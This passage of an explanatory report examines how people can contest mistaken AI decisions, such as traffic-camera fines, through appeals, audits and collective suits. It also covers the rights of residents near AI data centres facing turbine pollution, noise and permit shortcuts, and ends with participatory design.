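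The remedy should put the person back where they were before the mistake, as far as possible, and compensate them for what it cannot restore. It also has to correct copies of the mistake. If one shop has passed a wrong watchlist entry to five others, deleting its own copy leaves the shopper at risk in the other five. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation to tell recipients of the data about a correction or deletion, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

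Finally, a successful appeal should lead the deployer to look for other people with the same problem. In Queensland, a design fault wrongly gave 1,842 drivers double demerit points, according to ACS's *AI seatbelt camera wrongly fined 1,842 drivers*. If the state had corrected only the records of drivers who complained, the others would have kept their points. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) calls for remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules".

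### Fixed rules and open standards

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, distinguish four types of contestation along two dimensions. The law can set out a detailed procedure in advance, which they call a rule, or state a general requirement for courts and regulators to interpret later, which they call a standard. It can also give people only a procedure, or add a substantive right, meaning a test that the decision itself must pass. For a traffic-camera fine, the four types might look like this:

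| | Procedure only | Procedure and a test for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A second officer reviews the photograph within 20 days | The same, and the officer cancels the fine unless the phone is visible in the driver's hand |
| Open standard | The driver gets a fair chance to contest the fine | The same, and the fine must be reasonable in the circumstances |

Two of Kaminski and Urban's case studies illustrate the difference in procedure. Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and may not try to collect the disputed sum in the meantime. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to contest some automated decisions but does not specify a procedure for doing so.

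Fixed rules suit the appeal procedure, because a person without a lawyer can tell when a deployer has missed a 30-day deadline but not whether its process was "suitable". An open standard leaves the deployer to design the process, and few will make it easy to prove them wrong. The test for the decision itself often needs more flexibility. A rule that every belt must cross the shoulder is quick to apply to thousands of photographs, but it makes no exception for a passenger whose disability prevents this. According to *AI Camera Fines Dropped* (Freeman, 2026), many of the seatbelt fines that Western Australia withdrew concerned passengers, including children and people with disabilities. Freeman is the opposition's road safety spokesperson and has an interest in the cameras looking bad.

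Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 of the 116 published submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework, choosing those that mentioned appeals, redress or similar terms. The submissions disagreed about what contestability is but agreed that it should protect individuals, and they treated it as needing the same processes as a challenge to a human decision. On that view, a city can use its existing ombudsman. But the submissions came largely from companies, universities and industry groups, and a process built for human mistakes may treat each mistake as separate, whereas a software fault can repeat the same one 1,842 times.

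For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design, mostly to learn how explanation and contestation fit together. The experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest a decision, then discussed a French algorithm that flags welfare claimants for possible fraud. From their answers, the researchers distinguished explaining how a system reached a result from justifying that result against a norm. For example, a shopper can learn how software matched her face without learning why the shop bans people for life for stealing a sandwich.

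The experts also thought that neither explanations nor appeals would help much if the policy behind a system was unacceptable. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited partly through their own networks, but the lifetime ban illustrates the point. If the match is correct, an appeal limited to errors of fact will leave the ban in place.

### Why most mistakes survive

Suppose a system wrongly flags 500 people in a year. The deployer tells 60% of them, 10% of those appeal, and 70% of the appeals succeed.

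- People told: 500 × 0.60 = 300
- Appeals: 300 × 0.10 = 30
- Mistakes corrected: 30 × 0.70 = 21

The appeals correct 4.2% of the mistakes. A deployer could still say the process works well, since it received only 30 complaints and upheld most of them. The next table shows how much different improvements would help.

| Change | Told | Appeal | Succeed | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 70% | 21 (4.2%) |
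| Reviewers never miss a mistake | 60% | 10% | 100% | 30 (6%) |
| The deployer tells everyone | 100% | 10% | 70% | 35 (7%) |
| Half of those told appeal | 60% | 50% | 70% | 105 (21%) |
| All three changes | 100% | 50% | 100% | 250 (50%) |

The percentages multiply, so doubling any one of them would double the number of corrections. In this example, raising the share of people who appeal helps most, because it is only 10% and could double three times, whereas the other percentages are already above 50%. Putting a link in the notice, charging no fee, offering help from an advice centre and delaying the penalty until the appeal is decided would make appealing easier.

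Better still, the deployer can review cases without waiting for anyone to ask. One of Yurrita's participants wanted the city's own employees to contest the AI before sending a letter. A warehouse that checks every warning against the supervisor's notes can catch mistakes even when the picker lacks the time, confidence or English to complain.

### Appeals against traffic cameras

AI traffic cameras are one source of the few published figures on appeals against AI systems that affect people who never use them. In Western Australia, the cameras led to fines for 300,000 drivers in their first year, according to Cedar News' *AI traffic cameras fine 300,000 WA drivers in first year* (2026). Freeman records that in the first six months the state issued more than 53,000 seatbelt notices and withdrew about 2,000 of them, which were worth over $1.1 million.

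Reece Whitby, the road safety minister, said the withdrawals made up less than 4% of seatbelt notices and were a sign of "a good system". He also said the transport department had approved 60% of appeals. If that rate holds for seatbelt notices, and all 2,000 withdrawals followed appeals, about 3,300 drivers appealed, or roughly 6% of those fined.

The cameras' error rate probably lies between 4% and 60%. The 60% is probably too high because drivers who know they are innocent are more likely to appeal. The 4% would be right only if nobody who paid had a good case. If even 5% of the other 49,700 notices were wrong, that would be nearly 2,500 more mistakes, more than the appeals corrected. A seatbelt fine there starts at $550, so drivers have a strong reason to object. People facing a smaller loss, such as an embarrassing stop at a shop door, may appeal less often.

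In September, police prosecutors dropped hundreds of contested cases because they saw "no reasonable prospect" of conviction. Freeman asked what the government would say to motorists who had paid without contesting their fines. If prosecutors drop a case because of a flaw that other cases share, the state should find those cases and refund the fines.

### Whether reviewers catch errors or defer

People often check what an AI camera flags before anyone can appeal, and in the Australian state of Victoria they reject most of it. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), by the state's auditor-general (VAGO), reports that for every 1,000 vehicles photographed between July 2023 and September 2025, the AI sent 147 images to human reviewers. The reviewers passed seven of these to the police, who issued six fines. The reviewers therefore rejected about 95% of what the AI had flagged,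 so they do not appear to have been rubber-stamping its decisions.

The process encourages disagreement. Two of the contractor's employees look at each image independently, and if they disagree, a team leader decides. Staff can reject an unclear image, such as one where a wallet might be a phone. The police bear the cost and risk of a court case, which VAGO regards as an incentive to be accurate, though the incentive is weaker if few drivers go to court. These figures don't show how many of the six fines were wrong.

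Reviewers did worse in London, where Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed six police trials of live face recognition for a 2019 report. Of 42 matches, officers rejected 16 as not credible. They stopped 22 people, 14 of whom were the wrong person. The software has improved since, and the officers' task was harder than the one in Victoria because they had to judge a moving face before the person disappeared into the crowd.

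In *Automation Bias* (2012), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled studies of medical decision software and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a more encouraging result from a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault gave staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could also draw on what the caller had told them, which supports giving reviewers information that the software lacks.

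Having a human reviewer is weak evidence that an appeal corrects mistakes. WhichCar reports that Queensland issued 114,000 camera fines in 2024, each after a human review, but its auditors concluded that the review might not be robust enough to ensure fairness. A deployer can test its reviewers by adding known false flags to their queue and counting how many they catch. It can also have some reviewers judge the evidence before they see the system's answer. Alfrink and colleagues also recommend comparing human and automated decisions, since a reviewer's own bias can make results worse.

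### Random audits

Even a perfect reviewer cannot correct a mistake that nobody appeals. In the example above, 200 of the 500 people never learned they had been flagged. The deployer can reach them only by checking cases itself, and it should choose those cases at random, because complaints come disproportionately from people with the time and confidence to complain.

Suppose the 500 wrongful flags are among 10,000 flags. An auditor who checks 400 at random would find about 20 mistakes, almost as many as the appeals corrected. More usefully, the auditor could estimate that 3% to 8% of all flags are wrong, which would affect roughly 300 to 800 people. A deployer that had corrected 21 flags would then know it had missed most of the mistakes.

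If 12 of the 20 mistakes had the same cause, such as a camera facing the afternoon sun, the deployer could check the other 9,600 flags for that cause. That might uncover around 300 wrongful flags, far more than any realistic increase in appeals would.

Audits depend on what is in the record. An auditor can see from a photograph that a supposed phone is a wallet, but cannot see from a scanner log that a pallet had fallen in aisle 14. The picker knows about the pallet, so a warehouse needs appeals as well as audits.

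Keeping records for an audit can also conflict with privacy. Under Victoria's rules, an image must be deleted within 24 hours if the AI rejects it, within 30 days if a reviewer rejects it, or within six months if the operators need it for monitoring. VAGO found that the justice department had kept some images longer than this while checking the AI's accuracy. A department can avoid this by drawing its sample as cases arrive and finishing the audit before the deadline. It needs only the flagged images to estimate wrongful flags.

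### Challenging a system together

Appeals usually deal with one decision at a time, so Alfrink and colleagues recommend that groups be able to obtain explanations together, and that deployers publish appeal decisions to help people find others in the same position. Yurrita's interviewees mostly wanted to clear their own names first, but thought a group would have a better chance of challenging the system itself.

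Such challenges are also difficult for the organisations that receive them. For *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Alfrink and colleagues made a video of an imaginary city vehicle with an AI system that residents could dispute, and showed it to 17 civil servants in a large European city. The civil servants doubted whether the residents who took part would represent everyone else. They also said that the process would need to fit into existing democratic institutions, and that the city had limited capacity to build and run such systems responsibly. Their views are good evidence of the obstacles inside a city government, but not of whether residents would use the process.

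European law gives groups several routes to court, including Article 80 of the GDPR, which covers cases that non-profits bring for other people. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice allowed a German consumer association to sue Meta without anyone's authorisation and without naming a victim, as German law permitted. Such cases matter for face recognition because most of the people a shop scans will never know they have a claim. Article 80 does not allow claims for compensation without authorisation, but a separate EU directive on representative actions, in force since 2023, lets approved organisations seek compensation for groups of consumers.

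Mass claims are harder to bring in Britain. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a campaigner sought damages for about four million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked, and the Supreme Court blocked the claim because he had not shown what harm each person had suffered. The court was applying an older data protection law, but anyone bringing a mass claim over shop cameras still faces the same difficulty, because each shopper's loss is small and hard to prove.

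Winning an appeal may not fix the system that made the mistake. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) traces 43 public disputes over AI. Institutions denied responsibility, played down the harm, claimed trade secrecy or made small concessions, and sometimes helped individuals while keeping the system. Arkansas, for example, provided back pay to disabled people whose care hours an algorithm had cut, but it resisted an audit and dropped the algorithm only after lawsuits and a public outcry.

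Idaho used a formula to set disabled people's care budgets and called the formula a trade secret. Claimants argued that they had been given no real chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they secured a promise of a replacement, which the state had still not fully introduced by 2026. Anyone judging such a victory should therefore check the system again a year later. Disputes ended much faster where the harm was obvious and the institution had an easy alternative. In 2020, for example, the British government abandoned an algorithm for grading school-leavers within days of protests and used teachers' assessments instead. Pi and colleagues relied on public sources, so their cases probably leave out many people who complained quietly and got nowhere.

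On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI arm in San Francisco. The suit is the largest recent collective challenge, but it does not appeal any particular decision. It asks a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and calls five practices unlawful, including the development of superintelligence. No court had ruled on the claims when that report appeared.

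The non-profits may lack standing. Under that law, private claimants must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to counter a threat to its mission, but not if it did so merely to prepare for a lawsuit. The non-profits are also seeking a much broader remedy than the correction of a mistake. In Pi and colleagues' cases, challenges tended to stall when most of the harm still lay in the future and the demand threatened an institution's core business. Both conditions apply here, although a judge, unlike a protest or an open letter, can order companies to stop.

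## Protecting the neighbours of AI data centres

Jason Haley and Taylor Logsdon have no automated decision to appeal, but planning and pollution law cover the noise and exhaust they object to. The decades-old debate about environmental justice also addresses what polluters owe their neighbours, though mostly in cases about landfills and refineries.

The environmental justice movement took shape in 1982 in Warren County, a mostly Black county in North Carolina, where residents lay down in the road to block lorries carrying toxic soil to a new landfill. Police arrested more than 500 people, and the landfill opened anyway. In *Defining Environmental Justice* (2007), the political theorist David Schlosberg finds three main demands in such protests: a fair distribution of burdens, a fair procedure for deciding on them, and recognition of the people affected as equals whose lives and knowledge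 count.

The obvious problem in Southaven is the unfair distribution of harms and benefits, since residents breathe exhaust from turbines that power a chatbot for people elsewhere. The permit process was also unfair. According to local news reports that Gaffney cites, nobody from the permit board attended the hearing at which every speaker opposed the permanent power plant.

Recognition is harder to measure. Krystal Polk owns a house facing the plant, on land her great-great-grandparents bought. When a public utility built a gas plant nearby years ago, its staff visited several times to explain the project and hear concerns. Polk says nobody from xAI ever came to her door, and that its representatives have repeatedly stopped her relatives near the property to ask what they were doing there. She and her children now carry tax records to prove the property is theirs. She told Gaffney, "I feel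 like we are invisible," a complaint that money would not resolve.

### Rights that need no personal data

The Aarhus Convention, a treaty that European governments adopted in 1998, gives people legal rights to fair procedure. It binds the EU, Britain and most other European countries.

- **Information.** Anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and the authority normally has a month to reply. It can withhold some commercial secrets, but not information about emissions that matters for protecting the environment.
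- **Participation.** For listed kinds of project, the authority must involve the public early, "when all options are open", and take due account of what people say.
- **Access to justice.** People can challenge a decision before a court or similar body, at a cost that is not prohibitive. In England and Wales, an individual who loses such a case normally pays at most £5,000 of the other side's costs.

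People can use these rights even if no automated system has made a decision about them or processed their personal data. The rights also apply regardless of citizenship or residence, so they cover a family living across the border from a data centre. The all-subjected principle would not guarantee that family's inclusion.

The Aarhus Convention gives nobody a veto, since an authority can take due account of objections and still approve the project. Its list of covered projects also predates AI data centres. The list includes combustion plants with a heat input of 50 megawatts or more, which would cover large gas turbines, but a data centre that runs on grid electricity may qualify only if national law requires an environmental assessment. EU rules require operators to report each large data centre's energy and water use, but keep the figures for individual sites confidential. A neighbour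 could argue that the convention overrides this confidentiality, and an operator could answer that electricity use is not an emission.

The United States never joined, but Americans have parts of the same rights under various local, state and federal laws. Which parts apply depends on the project's stage.

| Stage | Who must be told | Who can object | What a challenge can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
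| Land use | Usually nearby owners and the public, if the site needs rezoning | Residents at a hearing, and those with enough at stake in court | Cancel the rezoning or land deal, after which officials may vote again |
| Air permit | The public for a major source, perhaps nobody for a minor one | Anyone during the comment period, affected people on appeal | Lower limits, better controls or delay, and occasionally refusal |
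| Power and water | Customers, through notices about rates or supply | Consumer advocates, large customers, sometimes residents | A different division of costs, or conditions on supply |
| Operation | Regulators, through emissions reports | Neighbours, by complaint or lawsuit | An order to stop, penalties or damages |

### Land use in Effingham County

In Effingham County, Georgia, opponents of a data centre campus for OpenAI filed three lawsuits in about ten weeks. The campus, which its developers call Project Camellia, would draw 3.2 gigawatts and cost $30 billion, according to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI and Georgia county leaders hit with Mafia-style RICO racketeering lawsuit*.

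Lee's *Citizen-led lawsuit challenges zoning for OpenAI Georgia data center* (2026) reported on 3 September that the plaintiffs in the first suit want a court to declare the site's zoning invalid. Winning would stop the project only until the county rezoned the land correctly. In the second suit, filed on 21 September, the plaintiffs accuse the county's development authority of breaking open-government laws (Effingham Herald, *Second Lawsuit Targets Effingham IDA Over OpenAI Data Center*, 2026). They have since asked the judge to void the land deal without a trial (Effingham Herald, *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal*, 2026). The second suit could achieve more, because it might undo the sale and force the authority to negotiate again in public.

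In November three residents accused OpenAI and local officials of fraud and racketeering, according to the Effingham Herald's *Third Project Camellia Lawsuit Alleges Racketeering* (2026). These are still allegations. The residents want compensation for lost property value, but winning it would not stop construction. OpenAI's finance chief has said the project must earn residents' trust, and the company has given $2 million for a local park and trail system, about $1 for every $15,000 the campus would cost.

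Secrecy often begins with a nondisclosure agreement. In Southaven, alderman William Jerome signed one a few days before the company announced its project, and could not discuss the project with his constituents. A developer has a fair reason to hide the price it will pay for land, since sellers would ask for more if they knew it. That reason does not apply to the power source, the water demand or the distance to the nearest home, and a council can refuse to sign unless the agreement lets it publish these facts.

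### Air permits in Texas

Omaira Garcia, who has a small ranch in Abilene, Texas, learned about the data centre next door when dust from the building site reached her home in 2024. The data centre, OpenAI's Stargate campus, now has a 360-megawatt gas plant with ten turbines about 500 yards from her house. "We're trapped here," she told Simon (2026), in *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*.

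American air law classifies polluters as major or minor sources by their potential to emit, roughly what their equipment would release in a year at full capacity, within any legally enforceable limits. A major source needs an environmental review and public involvement before construction. A minor source needs much less, which is reasonable for a small business such as a dry cleaner. Simon found that Texas regulators had let some data centres, including Stargate, avoid the major-source process by first obtaining minor-source permits, with little or no public notice. At least 15 gas plants tied to data centres are planned in the state.

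Abilene has a white majority, and about a quarter of its residents are Hispanic. Crusoe, which developed the site, told Simon that its investments were paying for fire trucks, school expansions and road improvements. OpenAI did not respond. The plant was running by March 2026, and there were plans to expand the campus. Those plans may give Garcia a better chance to object than she had the first time.

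Federal rules do not allow a company to split one project into pieces to keep each below the threshold for a major permit. A reviewer should therefore compare the first permit application with what the company was telling investors and the grid operator at the time. If the company was already planning the larger plant, the minor permit is open to challenge.

### Turbines in Memphis and Southaven

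xAI first used the method in South Memphis, near the historically Black community of Boxtown. It applied for a permit for 15 turbines in early 2025, and four months later, flights over the site by the Southern Environmental Law Center found 35. The county health department approved the 15. *Primary documents*, an unsigned chronology of the dispute, records that the county's air board dismissed an appeal in December 2025 as moot, meaning that there was nothing left to decide.

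By then, similar turbines were running in Southaven. Mississippi's environmental agency had taken four days in July 2025 to exempt them from permits, in a two-paragraph letter, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The agency called them "mobile" because they sit on trailers, and "temporary" because each would leave within 12 months. The exemption did not limit their number. According to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026), the company added turbines without telling the state beforehand, and the number rose from 18 in August 2025 to 69 in July 2026.

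The NAACP estimates in its brief that the first 27 turbines could emit 1,733 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and form smog. The next largest industrial source in the Memphis area emitted 743 tons. The NAACP's figure is for potential emissions, and nobody has measured the real total. Later filings allege more than 5,000 tons, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

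A comparison with the company's permanent plant, which does have a permit, shows what the exemption cost the neighbours:

- Temporary turbines: 1,733 tons ÷ 495 megawatts ≈ 3.5 tons per megawatt
- Permanent turbines: 425 tons ÷ 1,200 megawatts ≈ 0.35 tons per megawatt

The temporary turbines could emit about ten times as much for the same capacity. Skipping the permit avoided the pollution controls it requires, as well as the paperwork.

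The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter after 60 days' notice, unless the government is already diligently prosecuting its own case. The NAACP sued in April 2026 and asked in May for an order stopping the turbines. In June the US Justice Department tried to have the suit dismissed, arguing that only the executive branch may decide whether to enforce the law. *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) cites a Harvard programme's view that no American government had made this argument against such a suit before.

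Judge Debra Brown rejected it on 19 October. Four days later the department filed its own claim, asking Brown to declare that the NAACP's case against xAI cannot continue over the government's objection (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit and held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air plan, according to *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The ruling removes much of xAI's defence but does not decide whether the company broke the law.

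An order to stop would help neighbours far more than a fine. The maximum penalty is $124,426 per violation per day, and it goes to the US Treasury. If the court counted one violation for each of the 27 turbines in the complaint, the total would be about $3.4 million a day. Gaffney quotes an industry estimate that an AI data centre earns $10 million to $12 million in revenue a year per megawatt, or roughly $14 million to $16 million a day for 495 megawatts. Profit would be lower, but a company in a hurry might well choose to pay the fine.

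SpaceXAI says it is fitting the temporary turbines with emission controls, has spent millions of dollars on sound walls and silencers, and will remove all 69 by July 2027. It had shut down 11 by September, according to Corder (2026). The state has let 13 turbines stay beyond the 12-month limit that their exemption depended on.

### Electricity bills and water

People far from any data centre may pay for one through their electricity bills. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available. Its independent market monitor recalculated the 2025–26 auction without data centres and concluded that they had added $9.3 billion to the cost. That comes to about $140 per person, though businesses pay part of it. The monitor assumed that power companies would have built and bid the same way without demand from data centres,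 which is less plausible for years further ahead.

Extra demand can also lower bills, because more customers share the fixed cost of the wires. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that US states where demand grew between 2019 and 2024 tended to see smaller price increases. Both findings can be right, because growth is cheap while a grid has spare capacity but becomes expensive once capacity runs short.

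In March 2026 the White House asked AI companies to sign a voluntary pledge to "build, bring, or buy" their own power, and xAI signed. The pledge may protect other customers' bills, but it also encourages companies to put turbines beside homes, which shifts the burden from everyone on the grid to the people who live nearby. A better agreement would require companies both to cover the cost of their power and to obtain a full air permit.

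Unenforceable promises give neighbours little protection. xAI promised Memphis a plant to recycle wastewater for cooling, but the city never secured a binding agreement. Construction has paused, and finishing the plant would cost another $100 million, according to a local water group. Anthropic, which rents computing capacity at both Colossus sites, pays SpaceX that much in less than three days. The head of the city's utility told the council that he learned of the pause "at the same time as everyone else". The company's president says work could restart in early 2027.

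### A hum that the meter misses

According to *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances* (Freedman, 2026), residents filed at least six lawsuits over data centre noise in the first eight months of 2026. One concerns a Microsoft data centre in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, that opened in June. By late July, its neighbours had sued over a low hum that is hard to measure.

Most noise limits use A-weighted decibels, or dBA, which discount low frequencies because the human ear is less sensitive to them at moderate volumes. At 63 hertz, a deep hum, the discount is about 26 decibels:

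- Actual level: 70 decibels
- A-weighted reading: 70 − 26 = 44 dBA
- C-weighted reading, which barely discounts low frequencies: about 69 dBC

The operator easily meets a night limit of 50 dBA. But walls block high-pitched sound better than low, so closing the windows shuts out sounds like birdsong while the data centre's hum remains audible. Averaging the noise level adds to the problem, because a limit designed for passing lorries is poorly suited to continuous noise.

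In Southaven, an acoustics firm estimated that low-frequency noise from the turbines could be four to 16 times as loud as the background noise in a quiet suburb. That is a difference of 20 to 40 decibels, by the usual rule that a sound seems twice as loud with every ten decibels added. Haley, Logsdon and another resident have brought a class action over the noise.

Neighbours can sue over noise even if a data centre complies with the local ordinance. A nuisance claim depends on whether someone has unreasonably interfered with the use of a home, and in many states a meter reading within the legal limit is evidence but doesn't decide the case. Courts are slow, and a council can avoid the dispute by setting limits for low frequencies and steady tones, measured at night at the nearest homes. The council also needs a recording from before construction, because nobody can measure the original background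 noise afterwards. Operators fairly object that some of the hums people hear have other causes. Briefly shutting down the site would usually show whether it is the source.

### Health costs and who lives nearby

*The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates that air pollution linked to American data centres could cost the public more than $20 billion a year in health damage by 2030. The researchers projected the centres' electricity use, calculated the emissions from power plants and backup generators, and used a US Environmental Protection Agency model to estimate how much each county's air would worsen. They then used published links between pollution and illness to estimate the harm to health, and put a price on it.

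Each step of the estimate adds uncertainty. Forecasts of electricity demand for 2030 differ widely, and much of the total depends on the value assigned to an early death, which is more than $10 million. Nobody knows how often backup generators will run. Virginia's legislative auditors found in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that the generators run little and that existing rules largely control the harm, but this finding does not apply to turbines that run all day. The estimate also leaves out AI's benefits, so it can show that data centres' electricity bills omit a large cost, but not whether the centres are worthwhile.

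County averages are a poor guide to the air on one street. Logsdon put up three air monitors, and over four months of readings, fine particles exceeded the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time. The monitors could not measure how much came from the turbines. SpaceXAI says that monitoring shows local air meeting EPA standards. Both claims could be true if the company's monitors are in a different place. Independent monitors upwind and downwind of the plant would show whether the air gets worse as it passes.

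Estimates of who lives near a data centre depend on the area the researcher counts. The reported 94% Black share of residents within five miles of the Southaven turbines covers only the Tennessee side. Logsdon's neighbourhood, on the Mississippi side, is mixed-income. *Toxic Wastes and Race at Twenty* (2007) found that people of colour made up 56% of residents within three kilometres of hazardous waste sites and 30% elsewhere. Earlier studies that counted only the census area containing each site had missed much of this gap.

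Data centres fit that pattern less closely. The world's largest cluster is in Loudoun County, Virginia, one of the richest counties in America, and the neighbours in Effingham County are mostly white. The racial disparity around Memphis is real, but other sites may not share it. In Abilene, Effingham County and Southaven, residents complain that they learned of the projects too late.

### What Washington has withdrawn

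Since January 2025 the US government has removed most of its environmental justice policy:

- **January 2025:** President Trump revoked a 1994 order by President Clinton that told agencies to address disproportionate harm to minority and low-income communities, and a 2023 order by President Biden that extended it.
- **February 2025:** The EPA took down EJScreen, a public map that combined pollution and demographic data. Outside groups have put copies online.
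- **March 2025:** The EPA announced that it would close its environmental justice offices, and told enforcement staff to stop considering whether a polluted community was poor or belonged to a minority.
- **December 2025:** The Justice Department repealed its rules against unintended but unjustified discriminatory effects in programmes that it funds.
- **January 2026:** In a rule on gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, citing uncertainty.

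The administration argues that the law should protect everyone equally, whatever their race. A regulator can meet that objection by considering existing pollution instead of race, since a new source does more harm where people already have asthma and breathe dirty air. But equal protection also requires enforcement, and the EPA has brought no case over the Southaven turbines. Its administrator backed the attempt to end the NAACP's case, as Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) reported in July in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*.

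States can still go further. New Jersey's 2020 environmental justice law requires the state to refuse permits for certain new facilities, including major air polluters, if they would add to the disproportionate burden a community already bears. The requirement does not apply if the facility would serve a compelling public interest in that community.

### Pauses, agreements, shutdowns and payments

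A moratorium gives a council time to write rules before the next application arrives. In July 2026, New York became the first state to pause new large data centres. At least 15 states have considered restrictions, but about half of those proposals have failed, and Maine's governor vetoed an 18-month pause. A moratorium usually doesn't affect sites already running, and the time is wasted unless the council uses it to fix its zoning, noise limits and disclosure rules.

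A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises local groups benefits such as jobs, parks or pollution controls, often in return for their support. The groups can sue if the developer breaks the contract. Memphis instead has an ordinance that directs 25% of the property tax from SpaceXAI's facilities, up to $100 million, to projects within about five miles of two of the company's sites. Only 1% is set aside for environmental work. The money is useful, but the ordinance is weaker than a community benefit agreement because residents did not negotiate the terms and a later council could change them. Community benefit agreements also carry risks, since the developer may choose a friendly group to sign, or ask people to give up their right to sue before they know how loud the site will be.

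Monitoring with automatic shutdown limits the harm directly. Sensors in the exhaust stacks and microphones at the nearest homes feed a public record, and if a reading stays above the limit for, say, 15 minutes, the operator has to cut power. Stack readings should trigger the response to pollution, because street monitors cannot distinguish turbine exhaust from traffic fumes. Operators will object that interruptions are expensive, and a hospital's records system should not go offline because of a noise breach. But model training can be paused, since engineers regularly save its progress and can resume later. Texas already requires large new electricity users to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency, and a data centre that can do that can probably also cut demand so that its neighbours can sleep.

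Payment cannot replace consent, but it can stop a homeowner from being trapped. Since 2020, Danish households close to a planned wind turbine have been able to sell their home to the developer. A similar rule in Southaven would have let Logsdon leave without finding a buyer who did not mind the noise. It would also have made building near homes more expensive for the company, giving it a reason to look elsewhere.

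These measures work best together. A council has the most influence before it approves the site, so it should secure a binding agreement, limits and a purchase guarantee by then. After approval, it may have to rely on what Memphis's city attorney called "goodwill and corporate partnership".

### Tax revenue and weaker places

The case for welcoming data centres is mostly about money. Southaven's mayor expected about $60 million in extra revenue for the city, the county and the schools, and more than 100 jobs. The state's governor, Tate Reeves, has promised thousands of jobs and says the investment will keep electricity rates down, according to DeSoto County News (2026). The tax argument is strong, since $60 million can pay for many teachers. The argument about jobs is weaker once construction ends, because Virginia's auditors found that a typical data centre employs only about 50 people full-time.

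There may also be wider benefits. The Pentagon's chief AI officer told the court that keeping Grok running was "a matter of paramount national security". Brown called this irrelevant to whether the government could dismiss the case, but it may matter when the court considers ordering the turbines to stop, because judges must then weigh the public interest. Even if the claim is right, it is a reason to have the computing power. It does not explain why the turbines needed to run without the controls that the permanent plant will have, since skipping them mainly gained the company time.

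Mississippi's schools receive tax revenue from the data centre, while its exhaust can drift over Memphis. Sharing that revenue by distance from the exhaust stacks, on both sides of the state line, would be fairer, but both states would have to agree.

The most serious objection to giving residents power over local data centres is that it moves pollution to places where residents have less power. Rich towns have lawyers and residents with time to oppose a project, and a company they turn away will look for a poorer county that needs the money. There is some evidence of this around Memphis. A Southern Environmental Law Center attorney said the extra turbines in South Memphis disappeared around the time similar ones appeared in Southaven, and a senior xAI manager reportedly described the plan as copy and paste.

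Taking away people's ability to object locally would not help the weaker place, though, because it would lose its only defence too. It needs a minimum standard that applies wherever the company goes. If every state required a permit and modern pollution controls before the first turbine started, a company could still move from Memphis to Southaven, but it could not save time by polluting more there.

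## Giving affected people a say in how a system is built

A minimum standard protects people whom nobody consults, but it leaves most of a system's design open. While the law can limit a turbine's emissions, it can hardly specify how many minutes without a scan should count as idle time in a particular warehouse. The pickers there know more about that than a legislator does.

Participatory design gives people affected by a system a say in how it is built. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, trace it to Scandinavia in the 1970s, where workers helped design the technology they would use in their jobs. Shoppers, benefit claimants and pedestrians won't use the system that affects them, so they can usually take part only if they are invited, and whoever invites them decides how much they can change.

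### From being told to having a veto

In the 1960s, American housing and anti-poverty programmes were supposed to involve the residents of poor neighbourhoods, but many officials did so only for show. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sorts these efforts into eight rungs by how much power residents had over the outcome. The supermarket examples below are new and do not come from that paper.

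| Rung | What participants can do | In a shop with face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names | Loyal customers join an "advisory panel" and appear in the press release |
| 2. Therapy | Have their attitudes corrected | A workshop helps shoppers feel comfortable with cameras |
| 3. Informing | Learn what will happen | A sign at the door |
| 4. Consultation | Give their views | A survey |
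| 5. Placation | Advise, while the deployer decides | Two shoppers sit on an ethics committee of ten |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate | The company and a shoppers' council must agree on the watchlist rules |
| 7. Delegated power | Hold most of the seats, or a veto | The council can switch the system off |
| 8. Citizen control | Run it | Customers own the shop and vote on whether to have cameras |

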